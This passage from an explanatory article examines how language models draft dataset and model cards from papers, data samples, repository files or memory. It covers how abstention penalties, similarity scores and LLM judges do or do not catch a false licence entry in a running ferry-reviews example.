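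One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tests a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues that gives the model a threshold t, the minimum probability of being right at which it should answer. On one version of the scale, a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

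p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

The ferry card has six correct entries, three wrong ones (the licence, the annotators' nationality and the size) and a blank for the source of the data. At a threshold of 75%, each wrong entry subtracts three points, so the card scores 6 − 9 = −3, which is worse than an empty card. If the model had left the licence and nationality blank, the score would rise to 6 − 3 = 3, while completeness would fall from 89% to 78%.

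How confident a model should be before it fills in a field depends on the field and on the reader's decision. Suppose a company is considering the ferry reviews for a commercial product. If the licence field is blank, an employee has to spend a few minutes checking the README. If the field wrongly lists "CC BY 4.0", the company may not discover the mistake until the makers complain. A blank is therefore better unless the model is almost certain. A wrong entry for the language of the reviews would do less harm because anyone who opened the file would notice it, so a probable answer there is more useful than a blank.

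An empty field can also mislead, since someone may take a blank under personal information to mean that the reviews contain none. It would be safer to write "The paper does not mention whether the makers removed names", which would also give the reader something specific to check.

Blanks are also less useful if the model doesn't reserve them for doubtful answers. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, without source documents. At a confidence threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse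 than a model that never answered.

Unlike in these questions, a model drafting a card can look for the answer in a document. The results still suggest that telling a small model to leave the licence blank unless it is 90% sure could produce many blanks, but not where the model would have been wrong. Moon also estimated the probability that each answer was correct and applied the threshold outside the model. This worked better than the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but did worse than the instruction at 75% when Moon adjusted the probabilities on one set of questions and used them on another. Before relying on such probabilities for dataset cards, someone would have to check a sample of real entries, preferably for each field.

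Some of the researchers behind MetaGAI have instead tried to fill the blanks. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first searches the paper and hosting page, then completes any empty fields using entries from similar cards. Its rules forbid borrowing details unique to one model or dataset, such as developers and contact details, but allow borrowing properties that similar ones often share, such as limitations. The borrowed text raised the quality scores of 134 of the 237 dataset cards that went through this step.

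In their own example model card, however, the system borrowed the licence entry, "MIT", from similar models. The entry may be correct, but the licences of similar models are not evidence of it. The card marks the entry as borrowed, but this helps only if anyone who copies the licence into the metadata also copies the mark. Evaluation Cards, a project that documents AI test results, instead leaves a cell empty if the developer has not published a score. Readers who see an empty licence field know to ask the makers, which they have no reason to do when the field contains a borrowed "MIT".

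## What happens when the model works from data samples, repository files or memory?

Many datasets have no paper, and a paper can give an outdated size or leave out the columns. A model can instead draft the card from the data itself, from other files in the repository, or from what it learned about the dataset in training. These sources suit different fields of the card and lead to different mistakes.

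### Describing a table from its contents

Data portals publish many tables with little or no explanation. In *AutoDDG*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that 3,121 of the 23,520 datasets in one search engine had no description and another 2,346 had ten words or fewer. They built AutoDDG to write descriptions from the tables, mainly to help people find the datasets by searching. A description is only part of a dataset card, but it can cover the subject, size, columns and dates.

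If the ferry reviews were in a table, AutoDDG would describe them as follows:

1. An ordinary program reads every row and records each column's data type, range and number of distinct values. This is the data-driven profile.
2. A language model receives each column's name and some sample values and fills in a form. The form covers whether the column contains times or places, what kind of thing it describes, and how people might use it. This is the semantic profile.
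3. The model names the dataset's topic in two or three words, using the title, some sample rows and any existing description.
4. The model receives sample rows, both profiles and the topic. It writes a short description, including possible uses.
5. For search engines, the model can expand this into a longer version with as many related terms as possible.

The first step can correct mistakes in the documents. The program would count 45,000 ferry reviews, even though the paper and README both give 48,000. In a real case, the description of a New York City taxi dataset implies that all the trips took place in 2022, but the records span several years. But the full date range can mislead, because one mistyped date can change it.

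The model has more opportunity to invent details in the last two steps. In an example about wind measurements, the search version adds "Wind Turbine Performance" and "Climate Change" as related topics. These may help someone find the dataset, but if a card listed them as recommended uses, readers could mistake the model's guesses for advice from the dataset's makers.

Numbers can also change between steps. For a dataset on health insurers, the published profile gives the years as 2013 to 2022, while the finished description gives 2013 to 2023. The description may be right, because the sample values shown for the year column include 2023.

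In a study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the descriptions, and two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, judged their faithfulness. The judges received the sample rows, the profiles and the topic, and marked each sentence true or false. Faithfulness scores run from 0 to 1.

| Description | Score from GPT-4o | Score from Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, supplied with the dataset | 0.34 | 0.27 |
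| Column names and sample values only | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| AutoDDG, short version by GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| AutoDDG, short version by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| AutoDDG, search version by GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| AutoDDG, search version by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The low scores for the original descriptions do not show that people wrote less accurately, because the judges count a sentence as unfaithful if it adds facts that are not in the table, even if it is true. Zhang and colleagues explain that experts often add such facts, such as the location of wind measurements. On this measure, a card would lose points for correctly naming the source of its data.

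AutoDDG's own scores are probably too high. The judges' instructions include a worked example whose description gives wind speeds in metres per second. Neither the sample rows nor the profiles mention a unit, but the explanation treats it as correct. The example also marks a sentence about hourly timestamps as true because the semantic profile lists the resolution as hourly, although the two sample rows have times of 1:40 and 10:50. A language model wrote that profile, so a mistake it makes in the second step can later count as evidence for the description.

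The judges also gave only 0.80 and 0.65 to text consisting of column names and values copied from the table. Such text can hardly be false, so the lower scores may reflect how hard it is to judge fragments sentence by sentence. AutoDDG's score of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that 99% of its sentences are true.

### What a sample of rows can establish

A large table won't fit in a model's prompt, so a system without a profiling program has to rely on a sample. Suppose a model receives 400 ferry reviews drawn at random from the 45,000, and 320 of them have the label "favourable". The 95% confidence interval for the share of favourable reviews is:

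0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) ≈ 0.80 ± 0.04

The true share is probably between 76% and 84%, which is precise enough for most cards. The sample also shows the column names, date format and main language.

It is much less reliable for anything rare. Suppose 45 of the reviews, or 0.1%, contain a passenger's phone number. The chance that a sample of 400 includes none of them is about:

0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

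The model would therefore see no phone numbers two times out of three, and might wrongly write that the dataset contains no personal information. By the same calculation, if only 45 reviews were posted before 2015, the card would probably give too late a starting year. These figures assume a random sample. If someone sorted the file by date and the model reads the first 400 rows, it could misjudge even the share of favourable reviews.

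For the licence, a larger sample doesn't help at all. The makers could have released exactly the same rows under CC BY 4.0 or CC BY-NC 4.0, so the rows are equally probable under either licence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the rows are:

P(BY-NC | rows) / P(BY | rows) = P(BY-NC) / P(BY) × P(rows | BY-NC) / P(rows | BY)

The last fraction equals 1, so the odds stay the same. If these are the only two possibilities and the model starts by giving CC BY-NC a 30% probability, that probability will still be 30% after it reads all 45,000 reviews. Only a separate clue, such as a column that gives each review's licence, could change it.

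The same is true of consent and of most facts about the annotators. A column of annotator IDs could show how many people labelled the reviews and how often they agreed, but not their ages or how much they earned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are necessarily incomplete and suggest that users add where the data came from and how it was collected.

#### Languages and the make-up of text collections

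Hugging Face's *Librarian Bot* uses data samples to fill in one field of a dataset card, the language tag. It downloads some of the dataset's rows and runs a language-detection model on the columns that probably contain text. It discards languages that the detector predicts very rarely or with little confidence, then proposes a tag for the dataset's owner to accept. The bot is part of Hugging Face's effort to improve metadata so that datasets are easier to find.

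Discarding rare predictions removes false detections, but it can also remove a real minority language. If 1% of the ferry reviews were in Norwegian, the bot might tag the dataset as English only. In one proposal, the bot reported English with a mean probability of 99.97%. That figure is the detector's average confidence, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of English text.

Samples can also help check labels copied from elsewhere. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual collection in which each text has a language label from its original source, with a note that the label "may be incorrect". Running a language detector on a few hundred texts would give a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, although it could misidentify short or mixed-language texts.

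Neither the bot nor AutoDDG tries to infer who wrote the data. A model that guessed a reviewer's nationality from the language of their review would repeat a mistake that Nwatu and colleagues found with countries.

Sampling a language model's output can even give a rough picture of its training data when that data is unpublished. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers had each model generate between 5,000 and 10,000 texts from only a start marker, then used a second language model to sort the texts by type. Where they could compare the results with the real training data, the estimated and actual shares of web content had a correlation of 0.916. Features of writing style correlated more weakly.

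A high correlation means that models trained on more web content also generated more of it. The percentages could still be wrong, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 20 points too high. A card could use such a figure only as a labelled estimate.

### Cards drafted from repository files

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* reports the most detailed test of drafting from repository files. In the test, MCGenie used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft model cards for 48 popular models. It received files such as each model's settings and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, along with a paper for the 26 models that had one. The prompt allowed only information from these files and required a citation for each piece.

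The researchers removed the existing cards so that MCGenie couldn't copy them. On Hugging Face, a repository's card is its README, so the system had to work without the file that usually explains the rest of the repository. Someone drafting a dataset card from a GitHub repository, though, will often have a README.

When the researchers submitted the 48 repositories, 22 produced errors even without large files such as the models' weights, mostly because the input was too long. *MOLE* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit as one million tokens, the joint highest of the seven models it covers. The researchers fixed this by summarising long tokenizer files or removing other files.

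Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. The models found no errors in 26 of the cards (54.17%). The other 22 had between one and three incorrect sections each, with a median of one and an average of 1.41, or about 31 in total.

These results depend heavily on the jury. One juror was the model that had written the cards. The jurors saw only the cited files, so they could miss a contradiction elsewhere in the repository. The researchers didn't manually verify the errors the jury reported, and they don't describe any manual check of the sections it accepted.

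The published counts add up to 530 blank sections out of 1,536 (35%) in MCGenie's cards, compared with 512 in the human-written cards. A blank section can't contradict a file, so some cards may have passed partly because they contained less. If all of the incorrect sections had content, about 3% of the filled sections were wrong.

#### Wrong numbers and guesses from names

About 60% of the errors were statements that did not match the file they cited. Most involved facts or numbers, such as the size of a training dataset or the training settings. In some cases the files conflicted. For Whisper large-v3, a speech-recognition model, MCGenie took the number of audio frequency channels from the paper, which gives 80, but the configuration file gives 128.

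The same problem arises in dataset cards when the paper and the files give different sizes. A prompt could specify which source takes priority for each field, such as a row count for the current size and the README for the licence.

About 23% of the errors were unsupported additions, some of them guesses based on names. MCGenie inferred from the name llama-2-ko-7b that the model specialised in a language. Similarly, if the ferry dataset were called "ferry-reviews-no", a model might write that the annotators were from Norway, because "no" is the code for Norwegian.

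The remaining 17% or so involved citations that the jury could not verify or that matched one source but contradicted another. In the card for BLOOM, a large language model, MCGenie gave the vocabulary size as 250,880 and cited both the configuration file and the paper, but the paper gives 250,680. Two of the other reported errors arose because the researchers had removed or shortened files before passing them to the jury. (These percentages are approximate. The researchers count two cases as 8.5%, which implies about 24 errors in total, not 31.)

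#### What changed without the paper

To find out which types of file mattered most, the researchers removed one type at a time and had MCGenie write the cards again. The table shows how similar the new cards were to the first drafts, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical, and how many had no content in three sections.

| Files removed | Cards | Median similarity to first draft | Licence empty | Training datasets empty | Reasons for choosing training data empty |
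|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | — | 52% | 35% | 44% |
| Paper | 26 | 0.91 | 73% | 65% | 100% |
| Configuration | 46 | 0.95 | 57% | 39% | 41% |
| Tokenizer | 34 | 0.96 | 62% | 41% | 50% |

Removing the paper changed the cards most. Similarity does not measure accuracy, but the empty sections show that MCGenie lost information it could not find elsewhere. The other two changes had effects close to the ordinary variation between runs. Repeated runs of MCTidy on the same cards produced versions with a median similarity of 0.97, although MCTidy used a different model and had a simpler task.

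The percentages of empty sections come from different groups of models. The first row includes 22 models that never had a paper and whose cards probably had more blanks, so the table may understate the effect of removing a paper. The size of the effect on any one section is uncertain. For example, between 3 and 25 of the 26 cards in the second row could already have had an empty licence section before the researchers removed the paper.

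The paper is probably important partly because it is long. In the MetaGAI collection, Zhang and colleagues found that the median paper had about 10,000 words, while the median README on GitHub or Hugging Face had under 1,000. Without either a paper or a README, MCGenie had little ordinary prose to work from.

The warnings about copied numbers, conflicting files and suggestive names should apply to dataset cards too, because none of them depends on the type of card. A dataset's paper is also likely to be the main source for why the makers created the dataset. But the 54.17% figure does not carry over to dataset cards, because they have fields that model cards lack, such as annotators' pay and the consent of people in the data, and a repository may not cover these at all. A program can count the examples and list the columns directly from a dataset's files, so those fields could be more accurate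 than anything in MCGenie's cards.

### Cards written from memory

A model may be able to answer questions about a dataset without receiving any files, especially if many web pages and papers describe the dataset. *Unlocking Model Insights* (Singh, Lodwal and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this ability, again with model cards. The researchers wrote 20 questions on subjects such as training data, hardware and known biases, and collected reference answers for 25 language models, including BART, GPT-2 and T5. Students found the 500 answers in the models' papers, and an expert reviewed them.

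The researchers then put the questions to ChatGPT-3.5, LLaMA 7B and two small versions of Galactica, which Meta had trained on scientific text. An expert asked ChatGPT about each model in a single session, starting with a general prompt to draw out the information ChatGPT already had. The results are best read as a test of memory, because the researchers do not describe giving a paper to any of the models they tested. However, some of the questions refer to "the paper", and the researchers describe the results as showing a gap in the models' understanding of research papers.

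A second expert marked 100 answers from each system, covering five of the 25 models. The expert rated 25% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers completely correct, 43% partly correct and 32% incorrect. The other systems gave no completely correct answers, and 83% to 92% of each system's answers were incorrect. The marking was strict, since a completely correct answer had to include every crucial fact, but about a third of ChatGPT-3.5's answers contained no correct facts.

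GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time when Giner-Miguelez and colleagues gave it passages from dataset papers. Nearly all of its hallucinations in that test were built from text in the papers, whereas Singh and colleagues found invented dataset names and memorised details that were not in the papers. The two tests differed in their questions, marking, model versions and type of card, which limits the comparison.

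ChatGPT often gave the training hardware as three V100 GPUs, whichever model the question was about. LLaMA wrote that mBART, a translation model, had set a record on a test from 2014, but mBART's developers had used tests from 2016 to 2019. A reviewer with the paper for each model could quickly find that neither detail was there. But people are most likely to rely on a language model's memory when they don't have the documents, so they can't make this check.

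#### Mixing memory with papers

Some systems use the model's memory only when it appears to cover the subject. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used GPT-4o to collect 18,127 test results from 1,737 papers and describe the dataset behind each one. GPT-4o first received only the dataset's name and the relevant part, such as a language or subject. If it was confident, it wrote the description from memory. Otherwise, the system gave it the full text of a paper. GPT-4o's memory was insufficient for SVAMP, a dataset of simple arithmetic problems, so the system retrieved the paper that introduced the dataset.

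GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for 7,199 results (40%) from memory. Another 9,334 descriptions came from the paper that reported the result, and 1,594 came from the dataset's own paper.

Two doctoral students checked 40 of the records and gave the descriptions an average of 4.55 out of 5. Park and colleagues do not report separate scores for descriptions from memory and from papers, so the average doesn't show whether GPT-4o was as reliable from memory as from papers. If the sample matched the whole collection, about 16 of the 40 descriptions came from memory, and their average could have been anywhere from 3.9 (if all the others scored 5) to 5 (if the others averaged 4.25).

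The descriptions also cover only what a dataset is about and which tasks it tests. When Park and colleagues tried to add how each dataset was collected, they found "numerous inaccuracies". They don't say how many there were or whether they came from memory or from papers. A model can evidently write a good general summary and still be unreliable about how the data was collected, which matters most to someone checking a dataset's origins.

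#### Are famous datasets safer?

Neither Park and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues tested whether accuracy varies with how well known a dataset or model is. A language model's training data will contain more about a famous dataset, so it is reasonable to expect more accurate answers about it. Park and colleagues designed their system around this idea and expected GPT-4o to be less certain about lesser-known datasets. Singh and colleagues chose all their models from a list of popular ones.

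In their results, only a quarter of ChatGPT-3.5's answers were completely correct, even for well-known models. Newer language models may have memorised more, but their answers could still be out of date if a dataset's makers have since changed its licence or removed some of its data.

Singh and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to details that appeared often in the training data. Obscure datasets may carry a different risk. If the training data contained nothing about the ferry reviews, the model may describe how people usually make review datasets and write that crowdworkers labelled the reviews, which would sound plausible because it is true of many other datasets.

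Asking the model whether it knows the dataset offers only limited protection, because the model could confuse an obscure dataset with a famous one that has a similar name. Researchers could measure this risk by asking a model about datasets with very different download counts, without giving it any documents. They would need to count false answers separately from abstentions.

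## Can automatic scores detect a false entry?

The ferry card falsely lists the dataset's licence as "CC BY 4.0", taken from the paper's copyright line, when it is "CC BY-NC 4.0". This error is a good test for automatic scores because whether a score detects it depends on what the score compares the entry with.

| Score | What it compares the entry with | Likely result for "CC BY 4.0" |
|---|---|---|
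| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | The words of a reference card or of the retrieved passages | High against a reference card |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | The same texts, by closeness of meaning | High against a reference card |
| Entailment model | The retrieved passages | Half or full credit if they include only the copyright line |
| Completeness | The list of fields that the reference card fills | Full credit |
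| Answer relevance | The question | High |
| Model judge of faithfulness | The retrieved passages or all the source documents | Depends on whether the judge notices what the licence covers |

### Scoring the false licence

ROUGE-L is one of the scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If the reference has m words, the draft has n words and the subsequence has L words, the usual version is:

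precision = L / n

recall = L / m

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference entry is "The ferry review dataset has a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence", which has ten words. A draft that changes only "BY-NC" to "BY" shares nine of them, so the false entry scores 18/20 = 0.90. A draft that correctly gives only "CC BY-NC 4.0" shares three words and scores 6/13 = 0.46. The false entry scores about twice as high as the true one because its wording is closer to the reference.

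BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or part of a word, into an embedding. It pairs each embedding with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions. This helps when a draft uses synonyms. But with the false licence, every word except "NC" has an almost exact match, so the score should again be high.

Liu and colleagues had no complete set of human-written cards to use as references, so they compared each of CardGen's answers with the passages it had retrieved. Those passages averaged 614 words in one of their tests. If the passages contain both the copyright line and the sentence from the README, "CC BY 4.0" and "CC BY-NC 4.0" each share three words with them, and both entries have a ROUGE-L of 6/617, or about 0.01. The length of the passages also limits the score for longer answers. A 201-word answer copied exactly from them would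 score at most 0.49.

An entailment model has a better chance of catching the error. It classifies a statement as following from a text, contradicting it or neither (neutral). "The dataset has a CC BY 4.0 licence" neither follows from nor contradicts "This article has a CC BY 4.0 licence", so the right classification is neutral. But if the entry is just "CC BY 4.0", or the copyright line refers to "this work", the model may classify the entry as following from the text.

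Even a correct classification of neutral may cost the entry only half a point. Liu and colleagues turned the three results into numbers, apparently 0 for a contradiction, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for entailment. (The order printed in their appendix would give neutral 1 and entailment 0.5, presumably by mistake.) If e is the share of answers that follow from the passages and c is the share that contradict them, the average is:

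entailment score = 0.5 + (e − c) / 2

GPT-4 had the highest overall score for model cards, 59.42 out of 100, which means that the supported share (e) was about 19 percentage points larger than the contradicted share (c). The same score could come from 19% supported and none contradicted, or from 50% supported and 31% contradicted, so the average alone does not distinguish a cautious system from one that often contradicts its sources.

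Zhang and colleagues calculate completeness in MetaGAI as:

completeness = |K(draft) ∩ K(reference)| / |K(reference)|

K is the set of fields that a card fills, so correcting the ferry licence would leave the score at 8/9.

In CardGen, GPT-4 judges faithfulness by combining each question and answer into statements and checking how many of them the retrieved passages support. A careful judge should reject the statement about the ferry licence if the passages give CC BY 4.0 only as the article's licence. The answer relevance score would still be high, because "CC BY 4.0" is the kind of answer the question calls for.

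MetaGAI's judges check drafts against all three sources, so they would also have the README's sentence. Zhang and colleagues ask for separate ratings of faithfulness to these sources and of accuracy, which they define as correctness against domain knowledge. For all ten tested models and both types of card, the two average ratings differ by no more than 0.08 on the five-point scale. The accuracy rating therefore seems to add little to the check against the sources. A judge would also have no information about an obscure ferry dataset beyond those sources.

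Averaging also hides single errors. On a ten-field card, correcting the ferry licence would raise the mean ROUGE-L by only 0.01. If a judge lowered the licence's faithfulness rating from 5 to 1, the card's average would fall by 0.4. MetaGAI groups a dataset's name, makers, funding, licence and language in one field, so a wrong licence may lower that field's rating only slightly.

### Do similarity scores match quality ratings?

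In MetaGAI, Mistral-Small-24B's dataset cards had the highest ROUGE-L (0.270) but one of the lowest quality ratings (3.26). The quality rating is the average of the judges' five scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's cards had the highest quality rating (4.30) but a lower ROUGE-L (0.246).

Zhang and colleagues attribute Mistral's overlap to "naive verbatim copying" and conclude that ROUGE-L is inversely correlated with quality, but their results are too weak to support that conclusion. Across the ten models, the correlation is about −0.13 for both dataset cards and model cards. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for dataset cards runs from about −0.70 to 0.54. ROUGE-L is still a poor basis for choosing a model because it has no reliable relationship to quality.

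Copying may not be the only reason for Mistral's high overlap. A related model, Mistral-3-14B-Instruct, edited one of the two sets of reference cards. The models with the second- and third-highest ROUGE-L on dataset cards are both Qwen models, as is the small model that wrote most of the drafts the editors selected. Similar wording within a family could have raised all three scores. But GPT-OSS-20B, which edited the other set, came only fifth, so similar wording can't be the whole explanation.

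BERTScore barely separates the models, ranging from 0.102 to 0.193 on dataset cards. Its correlation with quality is −0.07. GPT-5-Mini had the lowest BERTScore but the second-highest quality rating.

Completeness correlates much more strongly with quality on dataset cards, at 0.80, although the correlation falls to 0.27 on model cards. The correlation is between averages for whole models, so it may help in choosing a system but not in finding the false entry on a particular card.

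*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* measured how similar MCGenie's cards were to human-written ones by comparing embeddings of whole cards and of individual sections. The cards had an average similarity of 0.9, but the jury of language models reported errors in 22 of the 48 that MCGenie drafted. Sections with little or no content had some of the highest similarities, averaging between 0.88 and 0.91. Sections that called for interpretation, such as recommendations, averaged between 0.76 and 0.80.

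Two blank sections are very similar, so high similarity can come from having little to compare. The 0.9 for whole cards also needs a baseline, because cards for unrelated models share the same headings and much of the same vocabulary, and may also score high. Comparing each draft with the card for a different model would show how much of the 0.9 comes from describing the right model.

### CardGen's scores by question

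Liu and colleagues published CardGen's automatic scores only for model cards. GPT-4 judged seven models' answers to five questions, none of which was about the licence. The table shows the range of scores across the models, out of 100.

| Question | Lowest faithfulness | Highest faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 68.87 (GPT-4) | 78.46 (Vicuna 13B) | 89.00–91.18 |
| Description | 49.77 (Claude 3 Opus) | 85.58 (GPT-4) | 90.95–93.26 |
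| Direct use | 38.28 (Mistral 7B) | 78.23 (Claude 3 Opus) | 89.12–92.55 |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 32.14 (Llama 2 70B) | 71.28 (Claude 3 Opus) | 91.39–93.75 |
| Summary of results | 63.87 (Llama 2 70B) | 86.44 (GPT-4) | 90.38–93.24 |

Answer relevance varies by no more than five points across the table, while faithfulness varies by more than 50. On the bias question, every model wrote answers that were clearly about bias, but the judge found support for less than a third of Llama 2 70B's statements on average. A reader could not detect this lack of support from the relevance scores alone.

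The next table gives each model's scores on bias. The faithfulness and relevance scores are for the bias question itself, while the other scores cover the card's whole section on bias and risks.

| Model | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.28 | 91.39 | 14.21 | 56.32 | 59.00 |
| GPT-4 | 64.20 | 92.03 | 18.20 | 58.81 | 56.00 |
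| GPT-3.5 | 55.17 | 93.75 | 20.21 | 59.29 | 62.41 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.64 | 92.99 | 17.10 | 57.24 | 55.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.23 | 92.69 | 15.85 | 55.48 | 57.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.77 | 91.56 | 15.07 | 53.76 | 54.59 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.14 | 92.23 | 17.20 | 56.55 | 58.42 |

Claude 3 Opus had the highest faithfulness but the lowest ROUGE-L and answer relevance. Llama 2 70B was less than half as faithful as Claude, but their entailment scores were less than a point apart.

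The choice of score also changes which model comes first overall. Llama 2 70B led on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and GPT-4 led on entailment. Mistral 7B led on BARTScore, which estimates how likely a text-generating model is to produce the answer given the passages. Human reviewers ranked Claude 3 Opus highest, but it led on none of the four scores. Llama 2 70B wrote longer cards than the other three models whose card lengths were published, averaging 6,210 words against 4,024 for GPT-3.5. This may partly explain its lead on ROUGE-L, because longer answers have more words that can match the long passages.

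Only the faithfulness judge's scores separated the models clearly, but that does not prove they were accurate. GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the tested models. It didn't consistently give its own output higher scores, since its summaries were rated the least faithful of the seven. Liu and colleagues compared its scores with those from GPT-3.5 and found an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 means perfect agreement). But both judges came from OpenAI and could share the same mistakes. The human reviewers ranked whole cards instead of checking individual answers, so their results can't confirm the judge's scores.

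Each tested model also retrieved its own passages, so a model with poor retrieval could score low on faithfulness because the judge never saw the supporting text. Many of the cards were for well-known models such as BERT, and a true answer about their biases could come from memory rather than from the passages. A low faithfulness score is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but it doesn't measure how many statements are false.

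### When language models also write the references

Comparing a draft with a reference card is reliable only if the reference is correct. If one of MetaGAI's small models copied the ferry paper's licence into the reference card and the editor missed the mistake, the reference would also give CC BY 4.0. The false entry would then have a ROUGE-L of 1, and the correct one 0.90.

Arda and colleagues give direct evidence of how much a model can gain from helping to write the references. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which drafted their reference answers, scored 0.861 on the test, while the best other system scored 0.709. Even on the ten basic fields, it scored 0.903 and the next best system 0.752. Arda and colleagues attribute most of its score to agreement with its own output and leave it out of the ranking. When they prepared new references for ten papers from another model's drafts, that model also had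 an advantage.

In MetaGAI, one Qwen model did several jobs and also took the test.

| Stage | Models used |
|---|---|
| Checking that the paper, repository and hosting page match | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
| Retrieving the evidence for the reference cards | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
| Drafting the reference cards | OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Editing them | GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-3-14B-Instruct |
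| Taking the test | Ten models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B |
| Judging the test | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B |

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct then came first, which could be partly circular. The matching step helped reduce 4,068 candidate entries to 2,541. Zhang and colleagues asked two experts to check 100 sets of sources, and the experts agreed every time. Their agreement shows that the question has a clear answer, but not how often Qwen answered it correctly.

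The retrieval step could matter more. If Qwen missed a sentence about consent when it collected the evidence, the reference card might leave consent out. Qwen could then miss the same sentence in the test without lowering its completeness score, while a model that found the sentence would get no credit for it. The published results don't show how much of Qwen's large lead in completeness on dataset cards came from its earlier role.

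Two models' results are also evidence against a simple family advantage. Qwen3-32B, from the same family, drafted some of the least complete dataset cards and received a quality rating of only 3.26. GPT-OSS-20B edited half of the references but still tied for the lowest quality rating on dataset cards, at 3.06.

That last result raises a separate doubt about the references, because one of the weakest models in the test edited them. Some of the edited cards could still list the wrong licence even if they are better on average. Editing three drafts is easier than writing a card, though, and human annotators preferred the edited cards to an unedited draft.

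As precautions, Zhang and colleagues chose editors from different model families than the drafting models, used both editors' cards as references and averaged the ratings of three judges. Using different families reduces the risk that an editor prefers its own style, but it helps less if the retriever never found the right evidence or if every model tends to mistake a paper's licence for the dataset's.

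Errors in the references affect completeness, ROUGE-L and BERTScore but not the judges' quality ratings. For the ratings, the main risk is that the Qwen judge favours Qwen's writing. On a sample of 100 cards, it rated Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's drafts 0.31 points above the references edited by Mistral, while the Llama judge rated them 0.86 points below. The GPT-OSS judge also rated the drafts higher, by 0.16 points, so bias towards its own model family is only one possible explanation for the Qwen judge's result.

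On dataset cards, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct led GPT-5-Mini by 0.24 points on the average of three judges. If the other two judges rated the models equally, the Qwen judge must have favored the Qwen model by 0.72 points to produce that lead. That gap is large but possible, given how much the judges differed on the references. Publishing the ranking without the Qwen judge would show whether the lead depends on it.

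### Do the judges agree with each other?

Appendix E of the MetaGAI paper reports the correlations between the three judges' scores on the 500 test cards. They are:

- 0.540 between Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B
- 0.226 between Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B
- 0.101 between Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B

Qwen's and Llama's scores agreed moderately, but Llama's scores were almost no help in predicting GPT-OSS's. The correlation between Llama's and GPT-OSS's scores was 0.101, which means they shared only about 1% of their variance.

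Zhang and colleagues point out that all three correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.001) and conclude that the judges differ because of their architectures, not random error. Significance shows only that a correlation is unlikely to be zero. It does not explain why the judges disagree, and random error could still be the main cause. (With 500 pairs of scores, a correlation of 0.101 would have a p-value of about 0.02. The calculation probably used more pairs, such as one for each combination of card and tested model.)

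They also argue that averaging such different judges makes the ratings more robust. A standard formula for the consistency of an average, Cronbach's alpha, can test this if all the judges are meant to measure the same quality. With k judges and a mean correlation r between them, it is:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Qwen and Llama alone, alpha is 2 × 0.540 / 1.540 ≈ 0.70. Adding GPT-OSS makes the average score less consistent, lowering the mean correlation to 0.289 and alpha to about 0.55. GPT-OSS's scores also barely correlated with those of the human annotators, so there is little sign that they reflect real problems the other two judges missed.

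Low consistency matters less for ranking models, because random errors partly cancel out over 250 cards, but it is a serious problem for deciding whether one card is reliable. Errors shared by all the judges do not cancel out in either case. If a card gives the paper's licence as the dataset's and all three judges accept it, their average score will be high.

Arda and colleagues chose their judge more carefully, comparing six candidates with human ratings of 60 entries. They selected GLM-5, which had a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. After they revised the scoring rules and rechecked the reference answers, GLM-5's kappa on the same 60 entries was 0.708, so the first figure had been too high.

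They then had two people rate another 200 entries, with extra difficult cases, while a third settled disagreements. GLM-5 agreed with the human ratings on 71.5% of entries, close to the 72.0% agreement between the two raters. But it was more lenient than the people in 45 of the 57 disagreements. Someone using such a judge to screen cards should expect it to wrongly accept more entries than it wrongly rejects.

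### A stricter score for short fields

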